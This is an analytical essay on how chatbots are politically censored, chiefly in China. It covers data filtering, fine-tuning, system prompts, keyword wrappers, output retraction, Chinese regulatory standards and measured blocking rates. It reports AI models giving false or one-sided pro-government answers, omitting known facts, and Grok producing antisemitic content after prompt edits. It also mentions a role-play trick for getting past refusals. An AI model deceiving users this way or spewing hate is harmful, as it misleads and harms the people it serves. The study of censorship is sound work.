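# Does political censorship of chatbots require any frontier alignment technique?

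## What does it mean to censor a chatbot, and what is the dispute about?

Political censorship of a chatbot means deliberately restricting or reshaping its answers on political subjects, either under government pressure or by choice of the company that runs it. The best-documented case is China, whose rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, list reports of similar state efforts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. A state-compliant chatbot is one that meets a government's legal and administrative demands on political content.

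Political censorship of chatbots seems to use many of the same methods that companies in every country use to stop their chatbots from giving bomb-making instructions. Researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions and values, have spent years improving these methods, and some critics now argue that their work equips censors. The critics may be right, but they assume that a censor needs advanced technology. A censor might need very little: some deleted web pages, a few thousand approved answers, a list of forbidden words, and a script that erases an answer from the screen.

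### How developers build and serve a chatbot

Developers first train a chatbot's neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the line "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?", a base model may write an answer or more exam questions, since both tend to follow such a line in its training documents.

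That question is a good test case because the event is well known abroad and taboo in China. On the night of 3 to 4 June 1989, the Chinese army moved into Beijing to end weeks of pro-democracy protest centred on Tiananmen Square, and fired on crowds in the surrounding streets. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to several thousand.

A censor can start by keeping that account out of the training text. Developers already filter this text to remove pornography, personal data and junk. Ball and Hackemann distinguish heuristic filters, which match keywords or block whole websites, from model-based filters, which use a trained classifier to assess each document. A keyword filter can drop every page that contains "June Fourth". A classifier could in principle drop pages that sympathise with the protesters without mentioning the date.

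Next, developers turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it further on example questions paired with the answers they want. A censor would add examples such as the Tiananmen question in fifty wordings, each followed by a polite refusal or an approved paragraph.

Preference optimization works from comparisons instead. The model drafts two answers to one question, and a person or another model marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict those marks, then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the marked pairs. A censor can control both methods by choosing who or what marks the answers and writing the instructions for marking. Constitutional methods replace much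 of the human marking with written principles, which a censor can edit. A model uses the principles to criticise and revise draft answers, or to pick the better of two.

All of these steps change the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Other controls act only when somebody types a question. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider usually places before the user's words. Wang and Göksel's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* reports that in the months before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI used a system prompt to instruct ChatGPT to refuse general questions about US voting procedures.

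A wrapper is software around the model that checks or changes inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. It may contain a word list that blocks any message with "Tiananmen" in it. It may also contain a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as allowed or forbidden. Sometimes the output check comes after part of the answer is already on the screen, and deleting or replacing that answer is called output retraction. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping before a refusal replaced it.

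The distinction between weights and wrapper is important in China's case because many Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone to download, while the wrapper stays on the company's servers. A developer that relied only on a word list would censor its website but release an uncensored model.

Developers can combine the layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes companies that spread safeguards over training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Those safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, but the same reasoning applies to political censorship. If a fine-tuned model still answers an oddly worded version of the Tiananmen question, a check on the output may block the answer.

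### What a censor may want to see on the screen

The crudest result of censorship is an open refusal to answer. Asianet Newsable, retelling a test by the technology site The Register, reports that Alibaba's chatbot Qwen returned an error message when asked to describe the events in Tiananmen Square on 3 June 1989. In a larger test, described in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Four requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned a blank, so only 12 of the 646 were blocked outright, which is a low count for topics that had already been censored.

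A chatbot can also deflect, which means answering evasively or pointing the user to official channels. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a clear example from tests by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders. In July 2025, during a scandal over lead poisoning in hundreds of Chinese children, DeepSeek replied that the government was already investigating and that its priority was to protect lives and health. When asked follow-up questions about who was responsible, DeepSeek gave the same reply in slightly different words.

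Omission is harder to spot. A chatbot asked about 1989 might describe the size of the square, its place in Chinese history and some student gatherings that spring, but leave out the shooting. DeepSeek-R1 prints its reasoning before its answer, so Qiu and colleagues could look for such gaps by comparing the two. On 72 topics, about 11% of the total, the reasoning contained keywords from the question but the final answer contained none of them. The measure is rough because an honest paraphrase could also omit every keyword, but no answer did so on the 20 harmless topics they used for comparison.

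Finally, the answer may be false or one-sided. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked Alibaba's Qwen3 models about subjects such as Tiananmen, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. One model answered a question about Uyghur traditions by saying that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting them. The same models sometimes answered the same questions correctly, so their weights contained the information. A model can therefore leave out information it has, although CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes Qwen as having no memory of Tiananmen Square.

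Researchers disagree about what to count as censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals that it can trace to the political sensitivity of the question, and sets aside omission and historical revisionism as "soft censorship". Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, count both refusals and omissions in about 156,000 descriptions of political figures by 14 models. But they discard the 8.8% of answers that failed to match a reference text from Wikipedia, because they consider a provider unlikely to steer its model into hallucination. The Qwen3 results cast doubt on that assumption for China. Discarding those answers would also have removed any deliberate falsehoods about politicians, along with honest mistakes.

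Noels and colleagues also try to infer the mechanism behind a refusal from its wording. They attribute error messages and phrases that recur word for word to guardrails around the model, and refusals in fresh wording to fine-tuning. This is a sensible first guess, though a model that learned one stock sentence in fine-tuning would also repeat it word for word.

What a study counts as censorship matters more now that refusal is no longer the usual form. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to current models. DeepSeek's latest model refused often. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, though not always. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited extensive documentation. A benchmark by the German company Aleph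 Alpha found a similar pattern, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). On 967 sensitive questions, six Chinese models gave balanced answers between 17% and 41% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and benefits from unflattering results for Chinese rivals, but Ozerov's separate test also found that DeepSeek refused more often than the other Chinese models.

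These forms require different techniques. A censor can write a word list in an afternoon that triggers refusals. But the censor has to shape the model's answers, through its training or system prompt, to get three fluent paragraphs presenting the official view of 1989 when a user phrases the question in an unexpected way. So an argument about which tools a censor needs must first specify which of these results the censor wants.

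### The claim that alignment research arms the censor

Ball and Hackemann presented their paper in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, where it won the award for outstanding position paper. A position paper argues for a view and doesn't have to report new experiments. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praised the paper for its "compelling, real-world evidence" and for making an argument that applies to any authority in any country.

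The argument defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, but alignment methods don't determine whose intentions and values those are. A company can use the same procedure to train a model to withhold bomb recipes or the history of 1989. Alignment methods are therefore dual-use, like nuclear physics, and can serve good or bad ends. Ball and Hackemann add that the bad use has already begun, and that each improvement in the methods also improves the censor's tools. In *The other side of AI safety* (2026), an article from LMU, the Munich university where Ball works, she says that whatever makes a model reliably block dangerous content can also make it reliably block legitimate information.

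They ask for benchmarks that detect suppression, outside audits, competition among many models, and more candour from researchers about misuse. They do not want alignment research to stop. They count a restriction as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have no recourse.

They divide building and running a model into three stages and rate what control at each stage requires, to show how a censor could use each method.

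| | Pre-training filtering | Post-training alignment | Inference-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training pipeline | Model weights | The running system |
| Computing resources | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of modification | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

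Inference-time control covers system prompts and the checks in the wrapper. Cheaper controls generally change the model less. Removing the events of 1989 from the training text takes a great deal of money and skill, and leaves a model that cannot describe them unless someone supplies the facts again. A line in the system prompt costs almost nothing and leaves the model's knowledge intact. Wang and Göksel found a similar pattern in their own three layers, where controls closer to the user were cheaper and easier to get around.

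The table's ratings can't show whether a censor gains anything by using a sophisticated tool instead of a simple one, which bears directly on the dispute. The middle column groups every kind of post-training together, so plain SFT on approved answers gets the same rating as RLHF or a constitutional method. The right-hand column also groups a one-line instruction with a purpose-built guard model.

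The evidence for actual misuse has a similar shape. For pre-training, Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies filter out problematic material and compile lists of sensitive keywords, and that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed an approved corpus. For post-training they cite the sets of test questions and mandatory refusals that the Chinese regulator reportedly requires. At inference time they have the vanishing Yi-large answer, and also Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, whose politics apparently shifted after edits to its system prompt. (One such edit was followed by antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler, so the cheap method isn't a precise one.)

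All this evidence shows that governments and owners intervene at every stage, but it shows much less about whether they use alignment researchers' methods. Keyword lists are far older than chatbots. A set of questions that a model must refuse specifies the behaviour but not the training method. The nearest thing to a constitutional method in the paper is a plan that the regulator revealed in May 2024 for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's political philosophy. A developer could build that chatbot with SFT or a long system prompt.

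Wang and Göksel, in an essay for the newsletter Reboot, argue that all AI alignment is censorship. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations, and observe that most alignment research consists of designing ways to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. They accept that some censorship is unobjectionable, but they think the word "alignment" hides who is exercising power. In their view, people who debate alignment usually worry that models or their users will become too powerful, and overlook the companies that make the models and the states behind them.

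This is a strong point about power, but as a claim about technique it counts too much as censorship. Post-training also teaches a base model to answer a question instead of adding more questions, as Wang and Göksel acknowledge, and that doesn't suppress content in any ordinary sense. A definition that covers both keyword filters and the most advanced training method also can't help anyone decide whether a censor needs the advanced method.

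When Ball and Hackemann consider the view that they exaggerate the risk, they grant that governments have other means of censorship. But their example is an outright ban on certain models, and they then turn to the legal safeguards of liberal democracies without asking whether cruder tools would achieve the same censorship. Their categories make that question hard to ask, because they already count keyword filtering and system prompts as alignment methods.

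### What "requires" and "alignment technique" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "require". It can mean that a chatbot needs a technique to win a regulator's approval. The standard is then whatever the regulator checks. If the regulator checks a known set of questions, a chatbot that handles those questions passes, however it behaves elsewhere.

Effective censorship requires more than approval does, because the restriction has to hold when a user leaves out the word "Tiananmen" and asks why a man stood in front of a column of tanks, asks the question in English, or puts it inside a request for a short story. Robustness is how far a restriction holds when the same request is worded differently. Effective censorship could therefore depend on a technique that approval doesn't require.

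Or a technique may be unnecessary but still help a censor at the margin, by making censorship cheaper, harder to notice or less annoying. For example, a good guard model lets through a tourist's question about the opening hours of Tiananmen Square, which a crude word list would block. Ball and Hackemann are most persuasive here. They point out that more accurate classifiers make censorship more effective, and that a provider can rewrite guidelines more easily than it can collect new preference data, which would suit a government whose political line changes.

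"Alignment technique" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a method's origin, so that anything alignment researchers developed always counts as one. Preference optimization qualifies on that reading, and if Chinese developers use it on political questions, then censorship does draw on alignment research. But preference optimization is now also part of generic fine-tuning tooling, the widely used software and recipes for adapting a model to any purpose. Free libraries offer it to anyone with a model to adapt, so a censor can use it without following alignment research.

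In the narrower sense, a frontier alignment technique is a method that researchers developed to make leading models follow values or rules and that such tooling does not yet routinely include. A censor's minimal stack is the smallest set of components that makes a chatbot state-compliant. The candidate components are data filtering, SFT, word lists and output retraction. To show that censorship requires a frontier alignment technique, a critic would have to find something that a censor needs, for approval or robustness, and that a competent engineer could not build from those four.

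## What does the state require of a chatbot?

China publishes much of what a company must do to get a chatbot approved. A short regulation sets out what a chatbot may not produce, and a long technical standard adds sample sizes and pass marks.

The Chinese central government regulates chatbots under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. Seven agencies issued the Measures, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Article 4 requires services to uphold core socialist values and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or social stability, or counts as "fake and harmful information". The Measures don't define these phrases, which could cover almost any criticism of the government.

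Article 9 makes the company responsible, as the producer, for whatever its chatbot writes. Under Article 14, a company that discovers illegal content must take measures such as stopping its generation or transmission and removing it, which gives output retraction a basis in law. The company must also correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities.

The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt.

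The numbers are in two later documents. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. Most of its content was carried over into the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and 01.AI, the maker of Yi-large, helped to draft it, so it presumably requires little that they couldn't already do.

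The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which isn't legally binding. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise wrote that the May 2024 draft might become binding in practice because it covers the documents companies submit when they apply to launch a chatbot.

### What a company has to build and measure

The standard's tests refer to a list of 31 "safety risks". Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest concern commercial wrongs, other people's rights, and reliability in fields such as medicine. The list names no events or people, so a company has to work out that an account of the 1989 shootings is covered.

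For testing, Appendix B requires a company to have a keyword library and classifiers that recognise all 31 risks. The library must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight socialist-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, and the company chooses how to distribute the rest. It must update the library at least once a week.

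The company also keeps three question banks, which it updates at least once a month. The main one has at least 2,000 questions and covers every risk. The two smaller banks have at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The company uses all these tools to run the following tests.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
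|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content | Main text |
| Filtered training data, manual check | At least 4,000 items per type of data | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Filtered training data, automatic check | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Model answers, manual and automatic checks | At least 1,000 questions per check | At least 90% acceptable | Main text |
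| Questions to refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refusals | Appendix B |
| Questions to answer | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refusals | Appendix B |

The main text of the standard is mandatory for anyone who claims to follow it, while Appendix B is labelled "for reference". TC260-003, by contrast, made all the pass marks mandatory, including those for refusals, and only recommended the sizes of the keyword library and question banks.

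The limit on refusals is the hardest test for a crude censor. The questions that a chatbot should answer must include at least 20 each on China's political system, its image, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a word list that blocked every mention of the Communist Party or Xinjiang would probably fail. The chatbot may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously trying to extract illegal content. A company could plausibly classify a question about 1989 as one the chatbot may refuse or as one it must answer.

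This limit may be one reason Ozerov found few refusals in most of the recent Chinese models, though DeepSeek operates under the same rules and refused often.

The data rules are easier to meet than they look. A "source" is one domain name, one supplier or one open dataset, and the 5% limit applies to the source as a whole. A foreign encyclopedia with a few thousand forbidden articles among several million would pass. The company would still have to remove those articles, because it must filter all its training data by keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods. For text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a companion standard, prescribes keyword lists and classifiers, which any competent data team can build. TC260-003 banned using any information that China blocks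 under its cybersecurity rules, but the 2025 standard doesn't repeat that ban. A company may use foreign data if it mixes in a "reasonable" share of domestic data, and neither standard gives a ratio.

Companies may not follow the data rules closely. Bit Wise cites an anonymous tech worker in Beijing who argued that companies could train on forbidden data and conceal it. That is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because an inspector can question a chatbot far more easily than read its training data. In April 2024, Alibaba openly called for fewer controls on training data, outside a few red lines such as national security, and more restrictions on output instead.

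Some requirements apply while the service is running. The company must check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and suspend people who keep entering forbidden content. TC260 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the 2025 standard lets the company choose and publish its own limit. Employees must also monitor the service and keep up with national policy. When a model runs on the user's phone or computer, the 2025 standard also requires checking the output against a keyword list that the company updates over the internet.

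### Whether a wrapper alone can pass

The standard's definition of "model-generated content" makes it hard for a company to do all of this with a wrapper and leave the model unchanged. The term means what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. The 90% pass mark applies to this content, and the test instructions in section B.2.2.2 use the same term. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), also uses one term in both places, so the match isn't an accident of translation.

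On a plain reading of the standard, testers have to judge a model's answers before any output filter deletes them. A company that downloads a model with no political training, then adds a word list and a script that deletes bad answers, could therefore keep every forbidden sentence from its users and still fail the test. If the model can't reach 90% without the script, the company has to change the model. This may be one reason Chinese models often keep to the official line even when somebody runs the downloaded weights without these filters.

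The necessary change may be small. The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each socialist-values risk. Three of those risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to the nation's security or image, and separatism or instability. At the minimum, they account for 150 questions, or 7.5% of the bank. A model could answer all 150 unacceptably and still score about 92.5% if it answered the other questions, on topics such as discrimination and privacy, acceptably.

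The refusal test is stricter about politics. The same three risks account for at least 60 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, or 12%. A model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88% of the bank and fail. But the wording is looser here, because the instructions refer to the model's refusal rate and don't use the defined term. A company could therefore argue that refusals from its word list should count. The drafters probably didn't intend them to, since TC260-003 put the duty to refuse in its chapter on service measures and the 2025 standard moved it to the chapter on the model.

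A system prompt is a harder case, because an answer the model writes under a long political instruction is still its direct output. A company could perhaps reach 90% that way without training anything. But Appendix B also tells assessors to look in the training records for evidence that the company optimised the model for safety, together with test results. A company with only a system prompt would have nothing to show them. It could still point out that Appendix B is for reference, and TC260-003 let companies substitute other measures if they could prove the same effect.

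### The training methods in the standards

The 2025 standard gives two examples of how to make a model safer in training. A company can collect questions that provoke bad answers, use them to improve the model, and test it again. Or it can do "safety fine-tuning" on annotated examples, which can be ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For problems that appear after launch, the standard lists instruction fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "and other methods", so a company doesn't have to use reinforcement learning.

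Another companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), defines preference annotation as scoring or ranking different answers to the same prompt. A note lists reinforcement learning as one way to train on the bad answers. In one example, a user wants to download pirated software. The good answer is a refusal that cites copyright law and suggests legal alternatives, while the bad answer offers download links. A censor could put a political question into the same format. The standard also gives this example as a question with a single good answer, which can be used for SFT, and doesn't require companies to use the preference version.

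The recommended amount of safety data is modest. Companies should have at least 200 safety examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total, including 600 for the three plainly political risks. At least one reviewer must approve each example. Safety examples should make up at least 3% of all annotated data. An earlier draft set that share at 30%, according to Bit Wise.

None of these documents mentions a constitutional method or requires any other method from alignment research, though the drafters evidently know the field's vocabulary. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard on training data comes closest. It recommends that companies check their fine-tuning data for "value alignment", which means finding and dealing with items that conflict with human values or ethics. A company could do this data check by hand, and assessors treat it as optional.

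### Who runs the tests

TC260-003 lets a company carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and Bit Wise reports, citing people in the industry, that almost all companies do it themselves. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign the report. The company also writes the test questions and the criteria for a bad answer, so it could make the assessment easy to pass.

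The test also involves little trickery. Bit Wise notes that the 2024 draft required only simple questions and answers, with no attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions. A model could pass by refusing a direct question about Tiananmen, yet give the same facts to a user who claims to be studying foreign misinformation. Bit Wise invented this example and adds that the Chinese chatbots on the market resist tricks this simple. The final standard still uses random questions from the company's own bank for the 90% test. It suggests training against questions known to provoke bad answers and requires companies to monitor for malicious inputs, but it sets no pass mark for resisting a persistent user. A separate standard on machine-learning security covers adversarial attacks and may apply in part.

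The regulator also runs its own tests. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the older algorithm registration is largely a formality, but registering a generative model involves several rounds in which the authorities test the model directly. The company also hands over its annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. According to Bit Wise, the authorities' tests may differ from those in the standard and are probably more rigorous. What these tests contain is the biggest uncertainty about what approval requires, because a model needs some robustness to pass if officials rephrase a question ten times.

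Companies therefore aim above the published minimums. The Chinese technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, reports that provincial offices of the CAC often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and showing a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase profits when compliance looks difficult, so its figures may be too high.

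Even so, a company would be unwise to aim for exactly 95%. A model that refuses 95% of the forbidden questions in a very large bank would fall below the pass mark in a little more than four out of ten random samples of 300 questions. A model that refuses 97% would fail in only about one out of fifty. So a cautious engineer might choose NetEase's figure without any pressure from a provincial office.

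### Filing and enforcement

Hundreds of services have passed the exam. By March 2025 the CAC had filed 346, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Each launched application has to display the name of its model and its filing or registration number. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. These totals leave out failed applications, so they don't show how hard the exam is, but they make it unlikely that approval depends on methods that only a few leading laboratories have mastered.

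Many small companies may not need to train a model at all. In 2025, local regulators registered another 330 applications or functions that call a model somebody else has already filed. Such a company can leave most of the political training to its supplier. TC260-003 had required anyone who built on another company's model to choose a filed one, but the 2025 standard drops that clause. Some readers took the clause as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get a licence if it fine-tuned the foreign model enough.

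A company that breaks the Interim Measures faces penalties under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover the case, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice would mean blocking it.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of requirements to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. According to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content by early September and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its declared targets were false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material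 and harm to minors. "False information" can include politics, but the penalties Xinhua describes were for face- and voice-swapping and for sexual or otherwise harmful content, not for a chatbot's political answers.

Still, the campaign reached chatbots. According to the CAC, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all tightened their review of training data and output for their chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot. The Beijing authorities also told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material. That order concerns platforms' content review in general, but it comes closer to a robustness requirement than anything in the question-bank tests.

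### Demands in other states

China's thresholds don't apply in the other states that Ball and Hackemann list, such as Russia, Vietnam and Iran. The engineering task depends on how a government enforces its demands. If a government only punishes forbidden answers after a chatbot gives them, the company has no pass mark and has to guess what will cause offence. But there may also be no limit on how often the chatbot can refuse to answer, and then the company could comply by using a word list far cruder than anything that would pass in China.

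## How much can be done outside the model, with word lists and retracted answers?

Chinese companies do a good deal of their censoring in the wrapper, partly because the rules require input checks. The wrapper is also the easiest part for outsiders to study, because it leaves traces in the data sent between the company's server and the user's browser.

### A question's path through a live service

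Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" The company's server checks the question for forbidden words and combinations of words. If it finds any, it sends back an error or a stock phrase such as "Let's talk about a different topic", without the model writing anything.

Suppose the user asks why a man once stood in front of a column of tanks, and the input check finds nothing wrong. The service may search the web and collect links and extracts, perhaps from Wikipedia or the BBC. It can run another check at this point and stop before the model writes anything. Otherwise the model starts its answer, and the server sends the text to the browser in small chunks so that the user can read along. An output check scans the answer as it grows. If "June Fourth" appears in the third paragraph, the server stops the answer and the browser replaces the visible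 text with an apology.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded this sequence in real services for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, which they presented at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. In one example from their slides, a user asks about mass surveillance in China. The server sends links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review, then most of a paragraph about cameras and arbitrary detentions in Xinjiang, then an error code. The user is left with a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

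### The trade-off between delay and leakage

A company could avoid such scenes by checking the whole answer before sending any of it. Nothing forbidden would reach the user, but a model that writes 30 words a second would take 20 seconds to finish a 600-word answer, and the user would see an empty screen until then. If the company instead sends each word as the model writes it and checks in parallel, the user doesn't have to wait but may read about the shootings before the text disappears.

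A compromise is to release the answer in blocks of 50 words and check each block first. The first words then arrive in under two seconds. This works well for a word list, because the software can search each block separately and only needs extra care with phrases that straddle two blocks. It works much less well for judging meaning, because a paragraph about 1989 may not criticise the government until its last sentence, when 550 words are already on the screen.

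Checking for meaning also takes more computation. A guard model that needs the context has to process the earlier text again with each new block, unless it can store its earlier work. For a 600-word answer checked in 50-word blocks, it processes 50 words, then 100, then 150, and so on up to 600, for a total of 3,900 words. Checking the same text against a word list takes almost no computation, even when repeated many times.

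### What five services blocked in March 2025

Ablove and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, all with web search on. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive queries and put each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025 they ran all 240 versions five times on every service, for a total of 6,000 attempts.

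A program opened a new chat for each query, typed it with human-like pauses and saved what appeared on the screen. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare the text that reached the user's machine with what the user saw. This let them distinguish a block by the wrapper from a refusal written by the model, which can look identical on the screen.

The table counts the queries that each service blocked in at least one of the five attempts. Each language column is out of 80.

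| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | All 240 | Stage with most blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 (49%) | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

The rates per attempt are lower because a service often blocked a query on one day and let it through on another. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of 1,200 attempts (42%), and DeepSeek blocked 230 (19%).

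The rates vary widely between services, even though they all have the same regulator. But they count only open blocking by the wrapper, so Doubao's 6% doesn't mean that it answered freely in the other 94% of cases. Its model may have been better trained to keep to the official line. Its sources may also have been more heavily censored, since 22% of its search results came from ByteDance's own news platform, Toutiao, which has to follow Chinese censorship rules.

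Input blocking was very consistent. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage, it did so in all five attempts. The plain question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 was the one that services most often stopped there, and these four all stopped it in both Chinese scripts. They did the same with "What does 'May 35th' mean?" (Chinese internet users invented that date as a way to write 4 June, so whoever maintains the lists is keeping up with them.)

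Output blocking was far less consistent. There were 349 output-blocked queries, counting a query once for each service that retracted or cut off an answer to it. The service did this all five times in only 29 of these cases. The paper's breakdown by service adds up to 32, so the exact number is slightly uncertain, but both figures are under a tenth of the total.

Even well-made output filters could produce this pattern, because a model writes a new answer each time and a fixed word list catches only the answers that contain a listed word. If six in ten answers to a question contain one, a perfectly reliable list has about an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of blocking five answers in a row. The consistently blocked queries fit this explanation. For example, DeepSeek kept retracting its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", which is hard to answer without writing "Xi Jinping".

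Qwen also retracted a correct answer to that question. The user's machine received two bland sentences naming Xi as president, but the screen showed only a content security warning. The retraction looks like a side effect of a crude rule, since no sensible censor would write one against naming the president.

The services had often sent most of an answer to the user's machine before retracting it. At DeepSeek and Qwen, the average blocked answer was close in length to a complete one. Kimi cut answers off earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes a word or two. When a service blocked an answer after a web search, it had also already sent the links it found, which for Kimi averaged 27 per query. Most users never inspect their network traffic, so these leaks matter less in practice than the seconds during which forbidden text is visible. The companies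 could also fix the leaks by accepting more delay.

The wrapper has more to block when a chatbot can search the web. DeepSeek's answers got through only 22% of the time when it completed a search, and 88% of the time when it didn't search. Perhaps it searched mainly on sensitive subjects, but the search results probably contributed too. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 attempts in which it let the input through and retrieved a Wikipedia link. Even a model whose training data contained nothing about 1989 could read about it in a search result and repeat it. A company can prevent that only with a check at the time of the search or the answer, or by limiting searches to a censored part of the web.

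Ablove and colleagues ran their main test from the United States. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan a few weeks earlier showed no regional differences in how the blocking worked. They didn't test from mainland China, where the filters might be stricter.

### Why companies fall back on older filters

Ablove and colleagues argue that companies add filters because alignment is unreliable. Training makes a refusal likely but doesn't guarantee it, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around trained refusals. A company also can't remove every objectionable page from its training data, and even a model trained on clean data can make things up. They argue that alignment alone won't protect a company if the law holds it responsible for each forbidden answer, so companies add the kind of filter they already know.

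Their own data offer some support. They found 57 short refusals that came from the models rather than the wrapper, 36 of them from DeepSeek. None of these queries produced such a refusal every time, and on average a model refused in three attempts out of five. The models also gave the official line inconsistently. In 2023 China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, lost his post after less than a year. When the researchers asked Qwen why in Simplified Chinese, it replied once that this was a normal rotation of officials. The other four times it described his dismissal and the reported extramarital affair.

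But the argument proves less than it seems to. Three out of five is no worse than the output filters' rate on most of the queries they blocked. Only the input filters were clearly more reliable, and they had the easier task, because a repeated question is always the same string of characters. The filters also don't show that alignment has failed, since the rules call for keyword lists and input checks however well a model behaves. Training may also account for more of the censorship now that Chinese models often give the official line instead of refusing, as Ozerov found.

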